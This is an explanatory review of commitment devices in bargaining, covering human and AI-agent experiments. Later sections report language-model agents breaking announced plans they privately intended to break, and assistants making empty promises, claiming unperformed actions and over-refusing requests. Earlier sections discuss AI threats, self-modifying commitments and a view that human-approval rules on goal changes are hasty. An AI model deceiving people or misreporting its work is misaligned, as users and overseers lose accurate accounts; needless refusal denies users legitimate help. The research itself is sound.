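Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this danger can push agents to commit too early. His argument concerns "consequentialists", meaning agents that choose actions entirely for their expected consequences, regardless of how the situation arose. Such an agent will make a threat if it expects the victim to give in, and will give in to a credible threat unless doing so would invite too many more threats. Whoever commits first can therefore control much of what the others do. Who counts as first depends on what the agents know, because an agent gives way to the commitments it has learned about before making its own.

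Agents would do better collectively if they all learned more before committing. But each gains by committing sooner, while the others can still adapt to its commitment. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. The pot grows as they continue, but each wants to stop just before the other does.

In his main example, two AI systems that have not yet met each commit to punishing bullies, but they define bullying differently. One treats as bullying any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get.

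These rules can conflict even in a simple case. Suppose A and B must divide 100 units of a material, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 66.7 and B 33.3, which is two thirds of the most each could use. If A insists on the second rule and B on the first, together they demand 116.7 units, and each thinks the other is demanding more than a fair share.

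One objection is that capable agents would foresee the disaster and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would face pressure to commit before they had done the necessary thinking. The Chicken example partly supports him, because each driver still commits 19% of the time despite understanding the game perfectly. But it doesn't show that agents would commit before they had finished useful thinking, because the drivers have nothing left to learn except each other's choice.

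Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo argues that they might be less rare among AI systems. An AI system could make a lasting commitment by changing its code, might be harder to retaliate against, and might care less about its reputation. These are reasons for concern, but they don't show how often commitment races would occur, and Kokotajlo says he is not certain the problem is a big one.

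### Refusing to give in

If everyone knows that an agent ignores commitments made to exploit it, nobody gains by making them. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) note in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* that many people already seem committed to ignoring such commitments by their sense of fairness and desire for retribution.

This policy works only if the other party learns of it in time. If the upstream farmer has already installed her machine, expecting her neighbour to pay, his refusal opens the dam. He can limit the damage by refusing only some of the time. If he pays with probability *q*, the machine gives her 16*q* + 7(1 − *q*) = 7 + 9*q* on average, which is less than 10 if *q* is below one third. Paying 30% of the time makes the threat unprofitable and still keeps the dam shut in 30% of the cases where she has already committed. The policy also requires him to recognise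 exploitation, which Kokotajlo's two AI systems disagree about.

Letting agents read each other's programs might make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive, but it might also let agents verify cooperative commitments, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. In the game of Chicken, a driver has no reason to throw away his steering wheel if nobody can see him do it. If the other driver sees it at once, he will swerve, so they won't collide, but the driver who committed first wins. Transparency therefore reduces the risk of simultaneous commitments but increases the reward for committing first.

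If every commitment had to be public for a fixed period before it became binding, the parties would have a chance to withdraw incompatible ones. But someone would have to enforce this rule, and each party might still wait for the other to withdraw.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach is to make conflict less harmful without deciding who should win. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a commitment a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves no party worse off, however the original conflict would have gone. In their main example, two countries want to annex the same desert containing oil, and each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. If both countries have armies and demand the desert, they go to war. Neither will disarm alone, because an armed country facing an unarmed one would get a payoff of 5, while the unarmed country would get −5.

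The countries can instead agree to leave their armies at home and tell their representatives to treat conflicting demands as if they would still lead to war. They might do this by tying the representatives' pay to the payoffs in the middle column.

| | With armies | What the representatives pursue | What the countries get |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand the desert** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
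| **Only the first demands it** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only the second demands it** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands it** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same choices as before, but if both demand the desert, each country gets 1 instead of −3. If each representative demands it with probability 1/4, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the agreement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

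The method's main advantage is that the countries don't have to know this probability or agree on it. In Chicken, by contrast, if each driver expects the other to swerve, both expect a payoff of 5. They would both reject a coin toss to decide who goes straight, because it would give each of them only 3 on average.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The representatives never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such actions doesn't change how they play.
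- They play games with the same structure in the same way, so a representative who would have demanded the desert with an army also demands it without one.
- They follow their instructions and cannot make further commitments of their own.
- Each country's instructions depend on the other country giving matching ones.

The second assumption is the most doubtful. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that context and the names of actions can influence people's choices. A representative who knows that no soldiers will die may also make bolder demands, unless her pay makes a clash as bad for her as a war would be.

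This problem is worse for parties that bargain for themselves. Suppose the drivers in Chicken agree that whenever both would have gone straight, they will stop and get 1 each. If the other driver goes straight, a driver now gets 1 whether he goes straight or swerves, and if the other swerves, he gets 5 by going straight and 3 by swerving. Both therefore go straight and get 1, less than the 2.67 they averaged without the agreement, because making conflict less harmful has encouraged them to demand more.

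*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes programs that keep their original demands and renegotiate only if those demands would produce a bad outcome. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, an agent will want to take part in renegotiation only if doing so doesn't lead the other agent to demand more. To check this, the agent has to verify what the other's program would have demanded if the agent had not taken part.

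Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid the problem in Chicken by bringing in an outside investor. The drivers write down "straight" or "swerve" but never collide. They then make payments so that each ends up with the payoff the original table gives for the written choices, including −9 each if both wrote "straight". In that case their real payoffs total 6 and the table's total −18, so the remaining 24 goes to the investor, who bought the right to it in advance. If each driver writes "straight" with probability 1/6, both do so with probability 1/36, so this right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The drivers split the price, which raises their average payoff from 2.67 to 3 each without changing their incentives.

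Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested other methods on randomly generated two-player games. Allowing the players to pay each other made safe Pareto improvements available much more often, but tended to make it harder to agree on which one to adopt. Safe Pareto improvements can thus lead to the same kind of disagreement they are meant to make harmless, though usually with less at stake.

In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on these methods. One of them is a surrogate goal, which an agent adds to its successor's goals to draw threats away from what it really values. The downstream farmer could appoint a manager who cares slightly more about a worthless statue than about the fields. If the upstream farmer would lose less by destroying the statue than by opening the dam, she will threaten the statue instead. The manager is about as likely to pay as he would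 be if she threatened the fields, but if he refuses, the fields survive.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that hasty commitments by these systems or their developers could rule out such improvements. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its goals without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human can be reached. The organisation plans to test whether current models endorse such commitments, study when agents would choose safe Pareto improvements, and prepare for AI systems to help with the research. It has found that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, though it describes this evidence as anecdotal.

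### What consent prevents

Unilateral commitments risk being incompatible whether they are unconditional, like the drivers', or conditional, like those of Kokotajlo's AI systems. If a commitment took effect only with both parties' consent, neither could bind itself to a demand the other had not accepted. They could still fail to agree, but they would remain free to change their minds.

Threats against another party depend on unilateral conditional commitments, and requiring that party's consent prevents them only if the requirement applies to the threat itself. Otherwise, the upstream farmer can install her machine without her neighbour's consent and then ask him to sign a contract to pay her 6. He would sign, because he gets 4 if he signs and 2 if he refuses.

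Dafoe and colleagues suggest, as a research question, that multilateral mechanisms may favour cooperation over coercion more than unilateral ones do. They also expect broad improvements in cooperative ability to do more good than harm, partly because gains in coercive ability tend to cancel out when everyone makes them. They consider this most likely when coercion only transfers wealth. In Chicken, coercion destroys wealth, and both drivers do worse when both gain the power to commit.

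The parties' consent also doesn't protect people outside an agreement, and both classes of multilateral commitment can harm them. When the two firms in the earlier duopoly agree to produce 3 each instead of 4, their combined profit rises by 4. Their customers lose 14 in surplus, which is what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay. The firms could also make a conditional commitment to flood the market if a third firm enters, which would threaten a firm that never signed the contract. Dafoe and colleagues list collusion and the exclusion of outsiders among the risks of better cooperation. Giving every customer a veto would make most agreements between firms impossible, so governments prohibit price-fixing instead.

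## Experiments with people

The theorems in the earlier sections are about players who find the right promise and respond to it correctly. Laboratory experiments test whether people do either. In most of these experiments, a computer enforces every promise for free.

### Paying the other player to cooperate

*Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Andreoni and Varian, 1999) tested a unilateral conditional commitment, a simple version of the promised payments that Jackson and Wilkie analysed. Before the game, each player names an amount she will pay the other for cooperating. The payment depends only on what the recipient does, so a player who defects must still pay a partner who cooperates.

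In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row gained 3 by defecting and Column gained 4, whatever the other did. Column therefore had to offer Row more than 3 for cooperating, and Row had to offer Column more than 4. Offers of 4 to Row and 5 to Column made cooperation the better choice for both.

In Andreoni and Varian's experiment, promises raised cooperation from 26% to 50%, according to *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005). Subjects played the game without promises first, so experience may also have affected the result.

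Charness and colleagues ran separate sessions with and without promises, which avoids this problem. Each of the 144 students played 25 rounds of one of three games, with changing partners. In the table, a "suitable" pair of promises is one that fully rational players could have made in an equilibrium that ends in mutual cooperation. The last column counts pairs in which both players cooperated, and the other two count individual choices.

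| | Cooperation without promises | Cooperation with promises | Both cooperated after suitable promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1** | 15.8% | 53.9% | 54% |
| **Game 2** | 17.5% | 68.1% | 60% |
| **Game 3** | 10.8% | 42.9% | 29% |

Promises roughly quadrupled cooperation in all three games, even though these games were harder than Andreoni and Varian's. In Game 1, mutual cooperation pays Row 40 cents and Column 52, while mutual defection pays them 28 and 24. Suppose Row promises 12 and Column promises 16. The payoffs become:

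| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 44, 48 | 24, 44 |
| **Row defects** | 40, 20 | 28, 24 |

Cooperating is now the best response to cooperation, but defecting is still the best response to defection, as in the stag hunt.

People made mistakes at both stages. In 32% of pairings, at least one promise was too small to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Promises that only just reached the minimum lowered the chance of mutual cooperation by about 32 percentage points compared with more generous ones. Someone who receives such a promise gains nothing by cooperating when their partner cooperates, so they can defect to punish a stingy partner without losing anything.

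People may also take a small commitment as a sign that the person making it is unwilling to cooperate. Casoria and Ciccone studied investments that players make before a Prisoner's Dilemma, and found that low investments led to less cooperation when the players had chosen them than when the experimenters had imposed the same amounts.

In Game 3, two thirds of the pairs made suitable promises, more than in either of the other games, yet both players cooperated in only 29% of those cases. Most of the failures came after the promises, when the players had to coordinate. The players also had less to gain, as mutual cooperation raised their combined payoff from 60 to 80 cents, compared with 52 to 92 cents in Game 1.

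In Game 1, both players cooperated 77% of the time when they made the same suitable promise. They did so 52% of the time when unequal promises brought their payoffs from mutual cooperation closer together, and 40% when unequal promises pushed those payoffs further apart. Standard theory does not explain this difference, but equal promises may make it easier for each player to expect the other to cooperate.

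Charness and colleagues recruited mainly students with high grades or degrees in mathematics or science because they wanted to observe enough suitable promises. A less selective sample might well make more mistakes.

### Contributing if enough others do

*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) tests promises that depend on how many other people contribute. *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) describes the game. Each of five players has 10 points and either keeps or contributes all of them. Every contribution returns 6 points to each player, so a contributor loses 4 whatever the others do. Each player ends up with 10 points if nobody contributes and 30 if everybody does.

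Under the mechanism, each player picks a number *k* from 0 to 5, which means "I will contribute if at least *k* others do." Picking 0 means contributing in any case, and picking 5 means never contributing, because there are only four others. The computer then looks for the largest group of contributors whose conditions all hold. Suppose the players pick 2, 2, 2, 4 and 5:

- A group of five would need everyone to accept four other contributors. The player who picked 5 does not, so this fails.
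- A group of four would give each contributor three others. Only the three players who picked 2 accept that, so this fails too.
- A group of three gives each contributor two others, and the same three players accept. They contribute and get 18 each, while the other two get 28.

The computer settles the ambiguity in "I will if you will" by choosing the largest group. If all five players pick 4, their conditions hold both if everyone contributes and if nobody does, and the computer selects the outcome where everyone contributes.

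The rule also lets players offer more without risk. Suppose three players pick 2 and the other two pick 5. Either of those two can switch to 4, which commits her to contribute only if everyone else does. She would then get 30 instead of 28. If both switch, all five contribute. But if only four contribute, the fifth player gets 34 and would get only 30 by joining them. Reischmann and Oechssler's model of gradual adjustment therefore predicts that groups will settle on either four or five contributors when everyone benefits from the public good.

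Reischmann reports on 195 people in groups of five that stayed together for 20 rounds. Twenty groups used the mechanism and 19 played the ordinary game, in which people chose whether to contribute. In some groups, everyone valued the public good equally. In others, each player had a 20% chance of getting nothing from it, and people knew only their own valuation. Groups with the mechanism contributed significantly more in both settings, and Reischmann and Oechssler found that all stable outcomes fitted their model.

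This is good evidence that conditional commitments help, because the only difference between the groups was that players with the mechanism had conditional options in addition to the two unconditional ones everyone had. But the advantage appeared mainly in the last ten rounds. Contributions in the ordinary game started surprisingly high, and in such games they usually decline with repetition. People negotiating a single agreement would not get ten rounds of practice with the same partners.

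*The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) extended the rule to contributions of any size, so that a player can offer to contribute *x* units if the total reaches *y*.

### Separate pledges and common commitments

When people contribute to a public good one after another, the first can commit to giving little and leave the rest to the others. Gächter cites an experiment in which first movers tried this in the early rounds, although fairness eventually had the stronger influence. If everyone in a negotiation commits at the same time, no one has this advantage, but the parties still have to decide what form their commitments take.

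Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, compared three forms in an experiment with 500 people. Groups of four could invest in a common project, and the members differed in wealth and in how much they gained from it. Each person first decided whether to join the negotiation. Those who joined had three minutes to exchange proposals under one of three rules:

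- **Individual commitments:** each participant commits only to an investment of her own, as countries do under the Paris Agreement.
- **Tailored common commitment:** participants propose a list with a separate investment for each of them, and a list binds them only if all accept it. Schmidt and Ockenfels compare this to the Kyoto negotiations.
- **Uniform common commitment:** each participant proposes one minimum investment for everybody, and the lowest proposal binds them all.

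The uniform rule makes it safe to propose a high number. One member, A, gets back 0.4 for every unit anyone invests, so investing one more unit alone costs A 0.6. If A made the lowest proposal and raises it by one unit, all four have to invest one more, and A gains 4 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.6. If someone else made the lowest proposal, raising A's changes nothing. The rule therefore leads selfish players to the best outcome for the group if at least three join, while under individual commitments each would commit to nothing.

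Each person played five rounds of only one version of the experiment, with changing partners. The table gives average investment as a percentage of the best level for the group, including the people who stayed out of the negotiation.

| | Individual | Tailored common | Uniform common |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enforced** | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| **Not enforced** | 34% | 34% | 52% |
| **Enforced, members all alike** | 41% | 58% | 57% |

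Both types of common commitment are joint pledges. When commitments were enforced and group members were unequal, one type nearly doubled investment compared with individual commitments, while the other made no statistically significant difference. Requiring several parties' consent was therefore not enough to raise cooperation, and the procedure for reaching agreement mattered more.

Participants who negotiated a tailored list reached agreement only 43% of the time. When they agreed, they committed to 87% of the best level on average, so the main problem was agreeing on a list. Each participant preferred a list that required more of the others. Lack of time does not seem to have caused the disagreements, because only 12.5% strongly agreed afterwards that they had needed more time. When all four members of a group were alike, equal investments were an obvious choice, and the tailored rule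 did as well as the uniform one.

Under the uniform rule, 82% joined, even though the rule's success might have encouraged people to stay out and benefit from everyone else's investments. This share was nearly the same as the 83% under individual commitments and slightly lower than the 88% under the tailored rule.

The uniform rule has a built-in advantage because anyone who joins accepts the lowest proposal, so the negotiation cannot break down. This worked well in a group of four, but among nearly 200 countries, a single government that proposed almost nothing would hold all the others to that minimum. Schmidt and Ockenfels therefore suggest starting with a few large economies and using trade measures and financial support to bring in the rest later. They also note that they imposed the form of the commitment, so the experiment doesn't show whether negotiators would choose the uniform rule.

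### What free enforcement hides

Schmidt and Ockenfels' sessions without enforcement allow a rough estimate of how much enforcing a commitment is worth. Up to the best total of 300 units, each unit invested costs one person 1 and returns 2.2 to the group, a net gain of 1.2. Enforcing the uniform commitment raised investment by 31% of that total, or 93 units, a gain of about 112 for the group. The same calculation gives about 50 for the tailored commitment and 40 for individual ones. If enforcement had cost each group 80, it would have been worth buying only for the uniform commitment.

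In the same sessions, people making individual commitments pledged 65% of the best level without enforcement but invested only 34%. With enforcement, they pledged 40% and invested 45%. A high pledge is therefore poor evidence of high investment when pledges are not enforced.

Even so, investment without enforcement was well above the zero that standard theory predicts for selfish players. The uniform commitment did better without enforcement than either of the other commitments did with it. *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money* reviews earlier experiments in which promises and verbal agreements raised cooperation, sometimes more than threats or punishment did. Part of a commitment's benefit may therefore come from people's reluctance to break their word, which requires no enforcement device.

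The four main experiments also leave out much of the work of making a conditional promise. The computer knew exactly who had cooperated or contributed, and nobody could dispute whether a condition had been met. Kritikos and Tan note that outside the laboratory, parties with conflicting interests may take a long time to agree on a contract or never agree on one, and that financial incentives may weaken their willingness to cooperate out of trust or reciprocity.

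## Experiments with AI agents

Researchers can give AI agents a commitment device, change one rule and rerun thousands of games. Some of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to favor actions that earn more reward. Two such agents that learn separately in the Prisoner's Dilemma tend to end up defecting. Other experiments use large language models, which are given the rules as text and choose actions without being trained on the game.

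### Contracts and mediators for learning agents

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, let learning agents sign contracts that transfer reward between them. One agent proposes a rule for the transfers, and any agent can veto it. If none does, the environment makes the transfers automatically. In their example, a player who defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma transfers 1.5 to the other, and the transfers cancel if both defect. With the payoffs used so far, a lone defector gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and so does the cooperator. Cooperating is now better by 0.5 whatever the other player does.

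Sharing rewards can also produce agreement where a joint pledge would fail. In the game Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river. An agent that spends its time cleaning gets no apples, so it would never pledge to clean, but it would clean in return for a share of the others' apples.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if the range of contracts is wide enough and agents see everything that happens, every equilibrium without empty threats gives the highest possible total reward. By contrast, the folk theorems for conditional commitments also allow bad outcomes. However, the agent that proposes the contract takes the whole gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player would get 1 without a contract, so it has no reason to reject one that leaves it with 1, and the proposer keeps 3.

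These contracts are multilateral and conditional. The parties bind themselves to a payment that depends on how they act, rather than to cooperating. When the payment works as a fine for defecting, however, the effect is close to a joint pledge to cooperate.

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) uses a mediator instead. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, the mediator learns to maximise the agents' total reward. Each agent learns to maximise its own reward and can either follow the mediator or act independently. Like the mediators in the theory, this one belongs in the unilateral conditional class.

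### Propose, accept or refuse, act

Zhu and colleagues call their joint plan design, described earlier, a Markov Commitment Game. Agents propose plans, accept or refuse them, and act at every step of a longer game, so each has to learn what to propose, which plans to accept and how to act without an agreement. The learning method, differentiable commitment learning, also accounts for how an agent's proposals affect the other agents' willingness to accept.

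The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why an agent's learning should account for the other agent's response. Suppose Column proposes to cooperate. If Row assumed Column would accept, it would propose to defect, to get 3 instead of 2. But Column would refuse that plan, both would defect, and Row would get 1. Once Row's learning includes Column's response, Row gains by proposing to cooperate. Agents can learn this with direct access to each other's decision rules or, in a decentralised version, from estimates of those rules.

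Agents trained this way learned to propose mutual cooperation and accept it almost every time. They cooperated because the device made cooperation rewarding, and they almost always defected when no agreement was in force. They also learned to accept plans in which they would defect while the other agent cooperated, and to refuse the reverse, so an agent that always proposed defection could not exploit them.

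Independent learners ended in mutual defection, and so did agents that used Christoffersen and colleagues' contract-learning method. The failure with contracts is weak evidence against them, because Zhu and colleagues did not hand-pick a set of contracts for the game, and without such a set the agents failed to find a contract that both would accept. Agents with a mediator came second in one version of the game and settled on neither cooperation nor defection in another.

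The length of a commitment can matter as much as its form. In another of the games, one agent can gain 2 only if the other loses 1, and otherwise both get 0, so no plan for a single step can benefit both. When Zhu and colleagues let the agents commit to several steps at once, the agents learned to take turns, and each gained a net 1 over every two steps.

The agents also played a public goods game in groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10. They agreed on a joint plan more than 99% of the time at every group size.

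This result comes from a version that penalises agents during training for proposing plans that would leave anyone worse off than they would be without an agreement. Zhu and colleagues added the penalty because mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and selfish agents may never explore enough to find the better one. Agents can still refuse any plan that doesn't suit them, but their proposals are no longer purely selfish. The players also have the same interests in this game, so they have little to bargain over. In Schmidt and Ockenfels' experiment, the people who had trouble agreeing on a list of commitments were those with unequal interests.

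Enforcement is free and perfect in these experiments, as in most of those with people. Zhu and colleagues note that their agents need a lot of experience, because they learn only from games played with their current decision rules, and that they can propose only definite actions, not randomized plans. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with the number of players. If each player has two options, it rises from 4 with two players to 1,024 with ten.

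### One benchmark for several mechanisms

Learning agents usually have to be designed separately for each mechanism, which makes the mechanisms hard to compare. A language model can read the rules of any of them. CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, uses this ability to compare mechanisms in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, the trust game and a three-player public goods game.

The experiments used five models, counted as six because Gemini 3 Flash played both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The others were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Each model was instructed to maximise its own points. In most conditions, every combination of models played every game three times. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in all.

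The mechanisms worked as follows:

- **Repetition:** the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round, and could see what everyone had done in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players changed partners every round and saw a record of the new partner's recent games. A second version also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediators:** each player designed a mediator, and the players voted on the designs. Each then decided whether to delegate to the winner.
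- **Contracts:** each player proposed payments that would depend on the players' actions. The players voted, and the winning contract took effect if all accepted it.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average payoff | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
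| Reputation, longer record | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it used step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games and earned the least.

The last column shows what would happen if users kept switching to the models that get higher payoffs. All models start with equal shares of the population, and at each of 1,000 steps, models with above-average payoffs gain share and the others lose it. The simulation only changes how common each model is, and the models don't learn. Without a mechanism, this process drives out the models that sometimes cooperate. With mediators or contracts, it mostly drives out models that use the mechanism badly. For example, GPT-4o and Qwen3 often failed to delegate to a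 mediator even when delegating would have raised their payoffs.

Tewolde and colleagues also proved that mediators, contracts, repetition and the longer-record version of reputation can all sustain cooperation in equilibrium. Each can support any combination of actions that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game, provided that repeated play is likely enough to continue, as it was in the experiment. Although this result applies to all four mechanisms, their average payoffs ranged from 0.23 to 0.80.

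The theorem shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Mechanisms differ greatly in what players must do to reach the cooperative one. With contracts, only one player has to be able to write a good one. In 94% of public goods games and 81% of Prisoner's Dilemmas, a proposed contract made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did, so the remaining decision was easy. With a reputation system, each player has to interpret a stranger's record and expect later partners to interpret its own in the same way.

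The models used reputation badly, cooperating less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record. Reputation also worked better when the game was less likely to continue. Theory predicts the opposite, because a good record is worth less when future rounds are less likely. A mechanism's having a cooperative equilibrium in theory is therefore a poor guide to whether it will help agents that are not fully rational.

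The results are less clear on how the classes of commitment compare. Repetition and reputation are not commitment devices, because players can still do anything in the next round. Mediators are unilateral conditional commitments, and contracts are multilateral conditional ones. Contracts may have scored higher because they need everyone's consent, but they also let players transfer payoffs, which mediators do not. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination only three times, so they base their conclusions on totals across many games.

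Contracts also did not work equally well for every model. In a separate test with the stag hunt, contracts were the only mechanism that failed to get GPT-4o and Qwen3 to cooperate. In the four dilemmas, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 1.14 on average under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude earned 0.56 because it was sometimes too generous.

### Contracts in code and in plain language

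*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies how the form of a contract affects cooperation. In its benchmark, CT-Bench, two copies of the same language model cross a four-by-four board. To enter a red or blue square, a player must give up a chip of that colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue. A player who reaches the far corner gets 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't gets nothing.

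Players can agree to pay for each other's moves, but without contracts nothing forces them to do so, and they failed to make 32% of promised payments. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 1% of the time and the smaller of two Qwen3 models 94% of the time. Some of these failures were deliberate, and others happened because the player had run out of chips.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, another language model turned the agreement into a list of squares showing who would pay for whom. Once both players accepted the list, a program made the payments. In the other version, the agreement stayed in plain language, and the extra model reread the whole negotiation at each turn to decide whether the agreement covered the move.

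On some boards, each player needed exactly two chips from the other to finish. The table shows how often both players finished on these boards and how many further payment agreements they proposed and accepted per game after signing.

| | Both finished | Further agreements proposed | Further agreements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 61% | | |
| **Contract in plain language** | 46% | 1.4 | 0.7 |
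| **Contract in code** | 79% | 3.0 | 1.4 |

Plain-language contracts and contracts in code both covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed four between them, so they usually had to make further agreements. They made half as many of these with a plain-language contract as with one in code. When models turned down a further trade, they cited the contract as the reason in 94% of cases if it was in plain language, compared with 74% if it was in code. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the plain-language contracts made the models overconfident that they had already arranged everything. Contracts in code list the squares, which probably makes a missing one easier to notice. This explanation relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not reveal what determined their choices.

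An incomplete commitment can therefore be worse than none if it discourages the parties from filling the gaps. The same could happen to people, but the evidence is limited. Every model except GPT-4.1 had only one run per board, and each model played only against copies of itself.

On other boards, the red player could finish alone but the blue player needed help. Contracts written in code raised the blue player's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the red player's. The weaker player got almost all of the gain, which is the opposite of Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem, where the proposer gets it. About half of these contracts gave each player the same number of squares, even though the red player could have demanded more.

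A third type of contract, which transferred points when a player finished, had more unequal terms. In 39% of cases on the same boards, only one player was due to receive any points, and the red player gained an average of 7.4 points from a take-it-or-leave-it offer. How the gains were divided therefore depended on what the contract let the players exchange, as well as on their bargaining power.

All three types are multilateral because both players must accept them, and conditional because each payment depends on a later move or on a player finishing.

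### Programs that other agents can read

Agents that read each other's programs can make unilateral conditional commitments. According to Lin and colleagues, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's tests of language models focused on small games that a payoff table can describe and relied mainly on the models' existing reasoning ability.

In Lin and colleagues' own method, a model revises one player's program while the other's stays fixed for that step. Players in a real program game can't rewrite their programs after seeing each other's, so the method is more a way to search for good programs than a test of whether agents will commit to one.

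Neither group compared readable programs with contracts or mediators. Tewolde and colleagues list games with visible source code among the mechanisms they would like to add to their benchmark.

### Announcements that bind nobody

Agents without a commitment device can still say what they intend to do. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language-model agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a non-binding public announcement (cheap talk), and then chose an action after seeing all the announcements.

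How often a model deviated from its announcements depended heavily on the game. In groups where all five agents used the same model, GPT-5.2 deviated between 15% and 97% of the time, Llama 4 Maverick between 10% and 99%, and Claude Opus 4.6 between 0% and 62%. In the games with the most deviations, the agents had already written more than 90% of them into their private plans.

Agents sometimes cooperated even when they broke their announcements. In the Diner's Dilemma, friends who split a bill equally each order a cheap or an expensive meal. Everyone gets 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one, but each does better by ordering the expensive one. GPT-5.2 agents broke their word 97% of the time and earned 2. Llama agents broke theirs 98% of the time but earned 2.99, because they announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one.

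In mixed groups, a single Llama agent earned much less than the other agents. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned an average of 0.82 per round, while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02, while the others earned 2.62. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. The Llama agent did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treated announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated them as cheap talk. When GPT-5.2 and Claude announced the cheap meal, Llama ordered it, but they ordered the expensive one. However, agents in Llama-only groups also ordered the cheap meal after hearing one another announce the expensive one, so Llama may simply favour the cheap meal whatever others announce. The gaps between the models were also much smaller in the other games, where agents that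 ignore announcements gain less from those that take them at face value.

When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both soon learned to announce truthfully that they would order the expensive meal, and they kept ordering it. Their stated trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, while their payoffs stayed at 2. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, believing each other gave them no reason to cooperate.

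### Promises that an assistant cannot keep

In all of these games, the agents can do what they announce. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied promises that an AI assistant has no means of keeping. For example, a chatbot that promises a reminder for tomorrow morning may not run again until the user writes to it. These are promises to users rather than moves in a game between agents, but they test the theory's assumption that an agent making a commitment has a device to carry it out.

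Tang and colleagues gave the models 293 requests, such as to remind the user to pay the rent or to report when a software test finishes. Without tools or information about when they would run, four small open models failed in 46% of their replies. They promised something impossible in 37% of all replies and claimed to have done something they hadn't in 9%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed only 4% of the time, mostly because it said that it couldn't help.

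GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own. Human reviewers found that it counted too many failures. If all the doubtful cases were removed, the rate for the small models would still be at least 31%.

Giving the small models a scheduler lowered their failure rate to 15%. In about 8% of the cases where keeping the promise required the scheduler, a model still promised to act but never used it.

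Three remedies had different costs:

- A short description of what the assistant could do between messages lowered failures from 46% to 25% when it had no tools, but made no difference when it had a scheduler.
- Explicit instructions to use the tool or decline removed most failures without tools. With a scheduler, they made the models refuse more requests that they could have met.
- Checking each reply and rewriting the faulty ones removed slightly more failures with fewer needless refusals. But this could only withdraw an empty promise and could not make the assistant schedule the reminder.

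Promises to send a reminder tomorrow and to report when a test finishes are both unilateral, but only the second is conditional. Conditional requests did not fail more often than unconditional ones. When the models had no tools, 19% of replies to monitoring requests failed, compared with 82% of replies to requests to remember something for next time. The models were more likely to admit that they couldn't watch for an event than that they would forget the conversation.

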